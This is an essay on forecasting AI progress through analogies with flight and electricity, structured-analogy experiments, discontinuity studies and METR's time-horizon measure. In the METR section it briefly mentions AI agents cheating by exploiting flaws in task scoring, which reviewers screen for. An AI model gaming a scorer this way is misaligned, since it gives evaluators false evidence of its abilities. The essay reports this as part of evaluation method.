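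Causal reasoning works well when people understand the parts. *The Outside View's Domain*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2008, points out that the Wright Flyer flew although every earlier machine had failed, and that engineers designed a craft to land on the Moon before anyone had landed there. They could calculate how the craft would behave because they had tested its components many times. In 2008 nobody understood neural networks well enough to do the same for AI, and nobody had a set of similar past cases to compare it with.

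### Eight conflicts and a hundred experts' guesses

An experiment can test Hanson's claim that even a crude comparison helps. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. In one, troops gathered at a border because a new dam was holding back a river. In another, a telecommunications company made a hostile bid for a rival. The experts had to choose each outcome from a list of three to six.

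Some experts simply gave their judgement. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each was on a scale from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome on the list it matched. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast. These are the average scores across the conflicts:

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
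| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The published version, Green and Armstrong (2007), reported the same main results. The fixed rule mattered because experts sometimes made predictions that contradicted their own analogies. In the 22 cases where this happened, the experts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent.

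The experiment is too small to be strong evidence. Two of the eight conflicts, the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport, produced about three quarters of the total gain. Across the other six, structured analogies beat unaided judgement by less than five percentage points on average. The 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they counted experts who could think of no analogy as unaided. The experts who could name several similar conflicts may have known more than the others.

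Even at face value, the results offer little support for most analogies about AI. The method worked best when experts knew several similar cases and had lived through the closest one, and nobody has comparable experience with the arrival of human-level AI. People who argue about AI often rely on one favourite comparison. In the experiment, experts with one analogy did only slightly better than those who tried to think of analogies and found none (34 per cent correct).

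A single convenient comparison can also mislead. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, it relied on the record of Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Critics objected that the port had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

### Is human-level AI at Kitty Hawk or on the Moon?

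In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, likens AI research from 1956 onwards to work on balloons, kites and gliders. He compares deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the engine that had enough power for its weight to make powered flight possible. Brooks expects AI to change the world as much as aircraft did. But he compares achieving human-level AI to reaching the Moon, which no winged aircraft can do however much its builders improve it. He thinks it will take something like a rocket, which works on different principles.

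Kokotajlo also compared deep learning to the engine that made flight possible, and took the comparison as a sign that human-level AI might be close. The history of flight can't settle his main disagreement with Brooks, which is about which event in that history human-level AI most resembles. Kokotajlo compares it to the Wrights' first flight at Kitty Hawk, and Brooks compares it to the Moon landing.

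Brooks says he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works", so the analogy adds no evidence for his beliefs. Aircraft can't reach the Moon because wings and propellers need air, and there is none in space. Brooks would need to show that deep learning must likewise lack something that human-level intelligence needs, but he does not name any such thing.

The timeline of flight also doesn't quite support Brooks's unease about forecasts that put human-level AI two, three or even seven decades away. Astronauts landed on the Moon only 66 years after the Wrights first flew. If AI reached the equivalent of that first flight around 2010, the same interval would put human-level AI in about 2076.

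Brooks could answer that nobody knows how strong gravity is in the case of AI, which is the best part of his analogy. To reach orbit, a rocket needs a starting weight of

full weight / empty weight = e^(v/u),

where v is the total speed it has to gain and u is the speed of its exhaust. From Earth, v is about 9.4 kilometres a second, and a good chemical rocket has a u of about 4. The full rocket must then weigh about 10 times as much as what reaches orbit. On a planet of the same density but twice as wide, v roughly doubles and the ratio rises to about 110. Brooks also imagines a planet four times as wide as Earth, where the ratio would be about 12,000 and chemical rockets would probably be hopeless. A modest change in the requirement can thus turn a difficult project into an impossible one. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published this formula in 1903, so from then on engineers could work out what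 a Moon rocket needed. AI researchers have no such formula for human-level intelligence.

A reader made a good objection to the essay. There is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful machines between today's AI and a human mind. The reader suggested comparing AI with chemistry instead. People once thought only living things could make organic molecules, but chemists learned to make them one after another.

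The Moon analogy also treats ability as a single height, whereas Armer described many separate dimensions. On one of them, predicting the shapes of proteins, the deep learning system AlphaFold already does far better than any person could unaided. Brooks can still say that no machine has the whole range of human abilities, but it has become harder to believe that those abilities are all beyond the reach of deep learning.

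### Electricity and the slow factory

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They argue against treating AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps soon superintelligent.

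Their main point is that a technology affects society when people use it, which can be long after somebody invents it. In slides on the essay, Narayanan divides this process into stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

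His historical example is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners who switched replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required.

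Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly, though they stress that they are not predicting an end to that improvement. They think many of the limits lie outside the machine. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and a more capable computer doesn't fix that delay. Unlike the limits Le Conte and Dreyfus proposed, this one concerns what people will do with a machine rather than what the machine can do.

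Narayanan and Kapoor do make some predictions about ability. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They think good teams already come close to the best forecast that the available information allows. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the tools people use, which can include AI. That is reasonable as a description of people, but it makes the prediction hard to test unless somebody specifies in advance which tools the human team may use.

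The guide also has evidence about adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to only 12 per cent in 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but a year later it apparently had just 200 million.

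Some of this evidence is out of date. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so growth had sped up again. Use of reasoning models also rose almost at once when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that daily use went from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. Adoption had been slow for a year largely because people ignored the menu for choosing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that a person who gets a better model without noticing hasn't yet changed how they work.

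### The replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies. That is correct, because a very unusual technology could also start slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their case depends on whether the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies will also slow AI, and AI's resemblance to electricity can't establish that by itself.

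Electricity couldn't help engineers redesign factories, and much of the delay in adopting it was the time they needed to learn how. AI can do some of the work of adopting AI, such as rewriting a company's software or training its staff, but it can't so easily get a regulator to approve a medical device or several governments to agree. The four decades that factories took are therefore probably too long an estimate where one firm can decide alone, but may be a fair guide where many people have to consent.

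Adoption can be fast without such obstacles, as it was in mathematics. Claude wrote out a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, overtaking a project with five years of funding. Nobody had to reorganise an institution first, and anyone with the right software could check the result. But the proof did not change how hospitals or schools work, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. If so, the blogger argues, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will remain for people, though Hanson (2008) notes that some rich people might still pay to be served by a person even when a robot could do it. Still, the blogger identifies a real weakness in the comparison with electricity, which took over particular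 kinds of work and left people free to move to others. If AI could do those other jobs too, that history would be a poor guide to wages and employment.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what could prove them wrong, mainly recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. In September 2025 they wrote that they hardly discussed it because it would not remove the obstacles outside the machine, and that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a large AI conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break of this kind, and that people should take the possibility seriously. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone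 out of work. The history of electricity can't show how likely recursive self-improvement is, because electrical technology did not design its own successors.

The 2026 evidence on ordinary use is more favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor also helped write a proposal to measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that is usually right but fails unpredictably needs somebody to watch it, which gives employers a good reason to adopt it slowly.

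Forecasts of AI's abilities may also deserve more trust than forecasts of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", while his predictions about society mostly did not. Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* offers a general reason: adoption depends on people's decisions, which recur less reliably than natural processes. That should make Narayanan and Kapoor cautious too, since their main forecast is about adoption.

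### How often does a technology jump?

If AI's abilities improve smoothly, people will have some warning of what is coming. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

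The researchers examined 38 trends, though Grace (2020) gives the number as 37 in *Discontinuous progress in history*. They found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of the trends and of more than 100 years in 15. Some of these jumps may only reflect poor data or a doubtful trend line. Only ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years that was also a clear break with the past.

These figures don't measure how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that they gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking people online and searching for abrupt graphs, and left around fifty unexamined or unfinished. The results are best treated as a loose upper limit. If only about a third of the trends that seemed most likely to contain a large, clear jump actually had one, such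 jumps are probably rare elsewhere.

Whether a technology jumped ahead of its past trend also depends on what one measures and what kind of trend one assumes. The first atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but were not clearly better value for money than ordinary explosives. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six trends for how well a product did its main job.

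The survey found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the two AI trends it studied. The best chess programs improved fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, which started the boom in deep learning, was not far ahead of its trend, though that trend covered only two years. Both results count against the idea that AI usually advances by sudden leaps. They are not evidence about language models, which became widely useful after the survey ended, or about AI that improves itself.

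Whether progress in flight was steady or sudden depends on the measure. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years ahead of the previous trend, a 19-year jump in 1956. But the speed at which a military load could cross the Atlantic jumped 351 years ahead in 1919, when a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but this had not affected the measure because none could make the crossing. The first that could was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

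AI could produce the same pattern in a workplace, because small errors add up over a long task. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time at each of 20 steps completes only about 36 per cent of tasks without a mistake, but at 99.5 per cent a step it completes about 90 per cent. An employer who needs nine tasks in ten done correctly would have no use for the agent until its accuracy reached about 99.5 per cent a step, and might then adopt it within months.

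## Do small, testable goals reveal what a technology can do?

An employer can find out whether an AI agent gets 95 or 99.5 per cent of its steps right by giving it some work and counting the mistakes, without needing an analogy. Supporters of stepwise goals think people can learn about the limits of a technology in a similar way. A comparison with birds or electricity rests on untested assumptions, and attempting something slightly harder than the last success tests one or two of them. If the attempt fails, the people who made it have a good chance of finding out which part is missing.

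Flight is a good case for examining this argument because Samuel Langley and the Wright brothers were trying to build much the same thing in the same years but took steps of very different sizes.

### Chanute's ten problems

In 1894 Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built railway bridges, finished a long survey of attempts to fly. He ended it by dividing the task into ten problems. Five concerned lift and power: how well air supports a wing, what engine to use, what should drive the machine forward, what general form it should have, and how much wing it needs. The other five were materials, balance, steering, takeoff, and safe landing.

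Chanute reported how far experimenters had got with each problem of flight. The lightest steam engines of 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and by 1894 Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8. Chanute therefore thought balance had replaced the engine as the hardest problem. Lack of balance had ruined almost every practical experiment in his survey.

Dividing the task also let Chanute compare designs with numbers. He estimated how many pounds each type of machine could lift per horsepower and what share of that weight would be left for the engine after the frame and one person. Multiplying the two gives the heaviest engine the machine could use:

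| Type of machine | Pounds lifted per horsepower | Share left for the engine | Heaviest engine, pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws | 45 | 1/3 | 15 |
| Flapping wings | 100 | 1/4 | 25 |
| Fixed wings | 100 | 1/2 | 50 |

In this table, flapping wings lift as much as fixed ones but come out worse because a frame that has to withstand constant reversals of strain must be heavier. This is a much better argument against flapping than the remark that steam wagons don't gallop, because an experimenter can check each number.

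The figure of 50 was too generous. The Wright Flyer lifted about 62 pounds per horsepower, of which the frame and pilot took up three quarters and the engine the remaining 15. But Chanute had also written, more cautiously, that engines of 10 to 15 pounds per horsepower might be enough if somebody solved the other problems.

Chanute was wrong about some of the other problems. He expected machines that rise straight up on a screw to replace those that run along the ground, and he hoped for a machine that would balance itself. Because he had separated the problems, these mistakes did not affect his conclusions about engines and wings.

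### What the Wrights corrected

The Wrights read Chanute's survey in 1899 and agreed with him about balance. They put off the engine until they had a glider they could control, and each stage before that tested something the next one would depend on:

| Stage | What it tested | What happened | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kite, 1899 | Whether twisting the wings tilts the craft | It did | They used the method on a glider |
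| Glider, 1900 | Whether published figures for lift were right | It lifted too little | They built larger, more curved wings |
| Glider, 1901 | The larger wings, and turning | It had about a third of the expected lift and sometimes turned the wrong way | They measured lift for themselves |
| Wind tunnel, 1901 | As many as 200 small wing shapes | Long, narrow wings did better | They designed new wings |
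| Glider, 1902 | The new wings, and a fixed tail | It lifted well but sometimes slid sideways into the sand | They made the tail a movable rudder |
| Flyer, 1903 | An engine and propellers | It made four flights, the longest 59 seconds | They spent two more years improving control |

The missing lift came partly from a number that engineers had trusted for over a century. They calculated lift as

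lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient,

where k is a constant for the pressure of air and the coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. With pounds, square feet and miles an hour, the usual value of k was 0.005. The wind pressures that Mather printed in 1885 imply the same figure. The Wrights worked out a value of about 0.0033 from their own tests, close to the modern one and to what Langley had found with his whirling arm. A wing that should have lifted 300 pounds on paper would therefore have lifted about 200. Most of the remaining shortfall came from the shape of the wings, which were shorter, broader and differently curved from the ones in the published tables.

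It was more surprising to discover that the glider sometimes turned the wrong way. To tilt the glider, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. That side also had more drag, which held it back and could swing the nose towards it, away from the intended turn. A fixed tail helped with this but caused the sideways slides of 1902. A rudder that moved as the wings twisted fixed both problems. Nobody had predicted the wrong turns by comparing gliders with birds, and they could not appear until somebody had a glider that tilted on command.

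### Langley's large step

Langley had started with small steps too, from his whirling arm to the steam-driven model that flew over the Potomac in 1896. In 1898 the US War Department gave him $50,000 for a machine that could carry a person. His team tested the design with a quarter-size model with a petrol engine, which flew in August 1903. They tested the complete machine next, using a catapult to launch it from the roof of a houseboat with Charles Manly, who had never flown anything, at the controls.

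The full-size machine had about three and a half times the wingspan of the 1896 model. Simply enlarging the 25-pound model would have multiplied its weight by 3.5³, or about 43, to roughly 1,100 pounds. Langley's machine weighed only about 750 pounds with Manly aboard, so its frame was much lighter for its size than the model's, although it had to bear greater stresses. Simon Newcomb had warned about this choice between weight and strength.

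Both launches ended in the river within seconds. Langley had tested a new frame, a new launching method and an untrained pilot all at once, so nobody could prove which was at fault, and he learned less from the crashes than the Wrights did from a bad glide. He blamed the catapult, while other people blamed the frame. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss made short flights in the same machine, but he had altered it heavily, so the flights only prolonged the argument. The Smithsonian Institution, which Langley had directed, did not publish a full account of the alterations until 1942.

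Langley's models also flew with nobody aboard and had to right themselves, so their success was little evidence that a person could steer a larger aircraft through a gust. Even if Kokotajlo is right that engines, not experiments, determined the decade of the first flight, the Wrights' experiments explain why their aeroplane flew with a weaker engine when Langley's did not.

### Goals without feathers

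Hayes and Ford use this history to argue that AI researchers should choose goals by function. They think it made sense at first to copy birds, since people who understood almost nothing about flight couldn't tell whether the beak mattered. Progress came when builders aimed for things like lift and steadiness and used whatever worked to achieve them. Building machines also gave people something to experiment on. A bird's wing is too complicated and flexible to make the principle obvious, and in Hayes and Ford's account people recognised a gull's wing as an aerofoil only after experiments with artificial wings.

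Hayes and Ford exaggerate how little birds contributed, since Wilbur Wright cited the way buzzards twist their wingtips to support his idea of twisting the wings. They also oversimplify when they write that the Wrights separated the problems of power, lift and control and solved them one at a time. The Wrights' way of tilting the glider created the turning problem, which they discovered only by flying the parts together. Still, the Wrights kept an idea from a bird only if it passed a test on a machine, which supports the main argument.

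Paul Armer's call for milestones applies the same approach to AI, one dimension of ability at a time. Hayes and Ford support this on practical grounds, because nobody can sensibly divide the goal of imitating a whole person into separate projects unless everyone agrees on a grand design for a mind. But people who work on computer vision can measure their progress without any such agreement.

In 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman used Armer's continuum to argue that research should continue. They admitted that existing programs were still near its low end, but thought the important thing was to keep moving towards the point that represents human intelligence. They said nobody had produced any evidence, argument or theorem showing that an insurmountable obstacle lay in the way.

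That was a good reason to carry on, but not to expect success. People usually have no evidence of an obstacle until they get close to it, just as the Wrights didn't know about the turning problem before 1901. Dreyfus thought Feigenbaum and Feldman were committing the first-step fallacy, but all three could learn from the next attempt if they agreed beforehand on what would count as success.

AI researchers have more trouble tracing a failure to its cause than the Wrights did. A builder can change a glider's rudder without changing its wings, but a language model's abilities all come from the same training and are spread over billions of parameters, so a failed task seldom reveals a missing part. Most modern milestones therefore measure how much a model can do without showing why it fails.

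### How METR times a task

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. It comes from METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, an average that one very slow person affects less than usual.
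2. An AI agent tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success, P, falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 1, P is 80 per cent on tasks a quarter as long as the horizon and 20 per cent on tasks four times as long.

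A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

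A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR wants long tasks to be like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault. This prevents a machine from reaching a milestone by doing many short tasks without any new ability.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that the models of the day almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

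Growth has since been faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

### When would a model do a month's work?

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To get from 27 hours to 167, the time horizon has to double

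log₂(167 / 27) = 2.6 times.

At 3.6 months each, that takes about 9.5 months, so the trend reaches a month of work in early September 2027. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows use an assumed value of 1 for b, which makes the 80 per cent horizon a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon and the 99 per cent horizon one ninety-ninth of it.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months after November 2026 |
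|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Today's true horizon is half as long | 3.6 | 13 |
| Doubling slows to every 7 months | 2.6 | 18 |
| The model must succeed 80% of the time | 4.6 | 17 |
| The model must succeed 99% of the time | 9.3 | 33 |

The date depends more on how reliable the model has to be than on whether 27 hours is exactly right. Someone who can easily check the work and throw away the failures may accept a 50 per cent success rate, but a hospital that wants its records system rebuilt will need a higher one.

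Even short-term forecasts of the horizon are difficult. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. The November figure was 27 hours, much closer to her January forecast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had changed the tasks and the year had a month left.

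### Tidy tasks and real work

The most serious objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and nobody has to persuade a colleague or guess what a customer wants. METR agrees, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that they do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. METR also compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new employee's work, since someone who already knew the project would need less time.

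METR argues in its defence that the rate of growth may carry over to other fields even if the length of the horizons doesn't. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, with longer horizons in some and shorter ones in others. It expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all valuable work.

Some evidence counts against this defence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models most easily because a computer can check the answers. If that kind of training caused the speed-up, the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to score.

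In November, METR added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's own researchers judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. So models are improving at work that needs judgement, but nobody can yet say how fast.

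Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that led its index of general ability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own staff's work. At 80 per cent success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam worked out the estimates from an index of many benchmarks, not from METR's own tests.

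A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. If the gap stayed the same size, models would be able to do real work about 18 months after they could do METR's tasks, and the trend would still be a useful guide. But Naam found that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If it keeps growing, METR's doubling time will not show when models can do real work, and somebody will have to measure the growth on real work directly.

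### Half the time

Critics often ask why METR reports the length of task that a model can complete 50 per cent of the time, when employers need a success rate closer to 99 per cent. METR's reasons are mostly practical. It would need a great many very short tasks to measure the length at 99 per cent, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a bug that makes it impossible, even a perfect model will score only 99 per cent.

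METR adds that the 80 per cent horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50 per cent one, so it expects the 99 per cent horizon to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the 99 per cent horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also warns that the logistic curve is very sensitive to how models perform on the easiest tasks. A few failures there flatten the curve, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one.

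The curve can mislead at the other end too. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its official horizon was 59 minutes because its failures on every task between two and four hours pulled the curve down. The essay criticises people for drawing conclusions about the future of AI, and about competition between America and China, from 14 samples in the range that mattered.

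### The yardstick runs out

METR has since added tasks, but long ones are still scarce. Of the 31 long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed real people on only five, and the other times were estimates. In March 2026 the whole set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR thought then that its horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6 the range was even wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

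Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours, each done by two specialists. This would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With 167-hour tasks, it would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the new tasks might be too easy within a year.

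The trend has held up better than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR averages only the successful attempts, so tasks that several people failed look shorter than they should. Counting the failures lengthened the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and other plausible errors could change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount does not affect their growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to the most capable people, which would make those tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong as well.

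Another difficulty is that doubling the length of a task may not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model can double its horizon several times between 2 and 30 minutes without having improved much.

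Cotra gives a reason to expect another flat stretch at longer task lengths. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they nearly always divide a project that takes years. If most very long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, a team of agents that can do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. So the step from 27 hours to 167 could be easier or harder than METR's earlier steps, and too few people have done tasks that long for anyone to know which.

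### Why a trend doesn't reveal a ceiling

A time horizon measures what a model can do now. To find a limit from the trend, forecasters would have to see growth slow down, and METR had seen no sign of that when it explained its choice of an exponential trend. But growth towards a ceiling looks exponential at first. Suppose that steady doubling would take the horizon to E hours by some date, and that there is a ceiling of C hours. A standard formula for growth towards a limit gives

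horizon = E / (1 + E/C).

When E is a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon is only 9 per cent below the exponential line. It drops to half the exponential value only when E equals the ceiling, and by then the horizon has reached half its final value. Measurements that may be wrong by a factor of two could easily miss the ceiling until that point. METR declines to fit a curve of this kind because tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

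The Wrights' flight records show that a strong trend can be a poor predictor. Their longest flight lasted 59 seconds in December 1903 and about 39 minutes in October 1905, equivalent to doubling every 4.1 months. If that had continued, an aeroplane would have stayed up for nine days without refuelling by the late summer of 1908. No aeroplane did so until *Voyager* in December 1986.

A trend based on two flights is far weaker than one based on seven years of AI models, and the Wrights stopped flying for more than two years after 1905 while they tried to sell their machine. But more practice would not have kept them in the air for nine days. The early flights were short because the pilots could not yet control the machine well. Longer flights depended on how much fuel the machine could lift, and the flight of October 1905 ended when the tank ran dry.

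## Can steady progress lead nowhere near the goal?

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers were about to reach a limit. Their programs had improved quickly at first, but he believed that more work on the same methods would not take them much further.

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, where students told him that computers had made his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and RAND then recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Paul Armer, who hired him, expected an impartial assessment, but "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" likened the field to the search for a way to turn lead into gold. Armer held the paper back for a while, then decided to publish it even though he disliked its conclusion.

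### The tree and its top

Dreyfus wrote his remark about the tree and the Moon in response to Feigenbaum and Feldman's definition of progress. The example that provoked him, given in a footnote, was BASEBALL, a program that answered questions about baseball games in very restricted English. Feigenbaum and Feldman's anthology presented it as an "important initial step" towards discovering how people understand language.

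A man at the top of a 30-metre tree may be nearer the Moon, by less than a ten-millionth of the distance, but he can't get any closer by climbing. Dreyfus contrasted this with approaching the speed of light, where each increase in speed takes more effort than the last but the same kind of effort still produces gains. Progress appears to slow in both cases, and Dreyfus asked which applied to AI research.

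Armer had argued that nobody had evidence of a limit close to what machines could already do. Near the end of the paper, Dreyfus replied that the researchers' own difficulties were the evidence. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and had mainly learned how complicated language is. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon had not improved in five years.

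Dreyfus also parodied Feigenbaum and Feldman's statement that nobody had found any evidence, argument or theorem showing an insurmountable obstacle, by having a fifteenth-century enthusiast say the same about the philosopher's stone. The parody is fair, since a lack of proof that something is impossible would have supported alchemy just as well as AI. But the failure of the alchemists' method didn't show that their goal was impossible. Dreyfus himself noted that people eventually made gold from lead by working on the atomic nucleus instead of with chemicals.

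### The box in the pen

Dreyfus took much of this argument from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation at MIT and organised the first conference on it in 1952. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) summarises Bar-Hillel's version of the first-step fallacy. Getting a machine to do something badly for the first time is usually much easier than then getting it to do it well. People who see the bad version assume that reaching the good one will take only patience and some further technical work.

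Machine translation researchers solved many problems in their first year and concluded that a working system was close, but they had solved the easy ones. Asia Times (2020) reprints the example Bar-Hillel used to show the kind of problem that remained. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need a universal encyclopedia to know such things, and he dismissed the idea of giving it one as fantasy.

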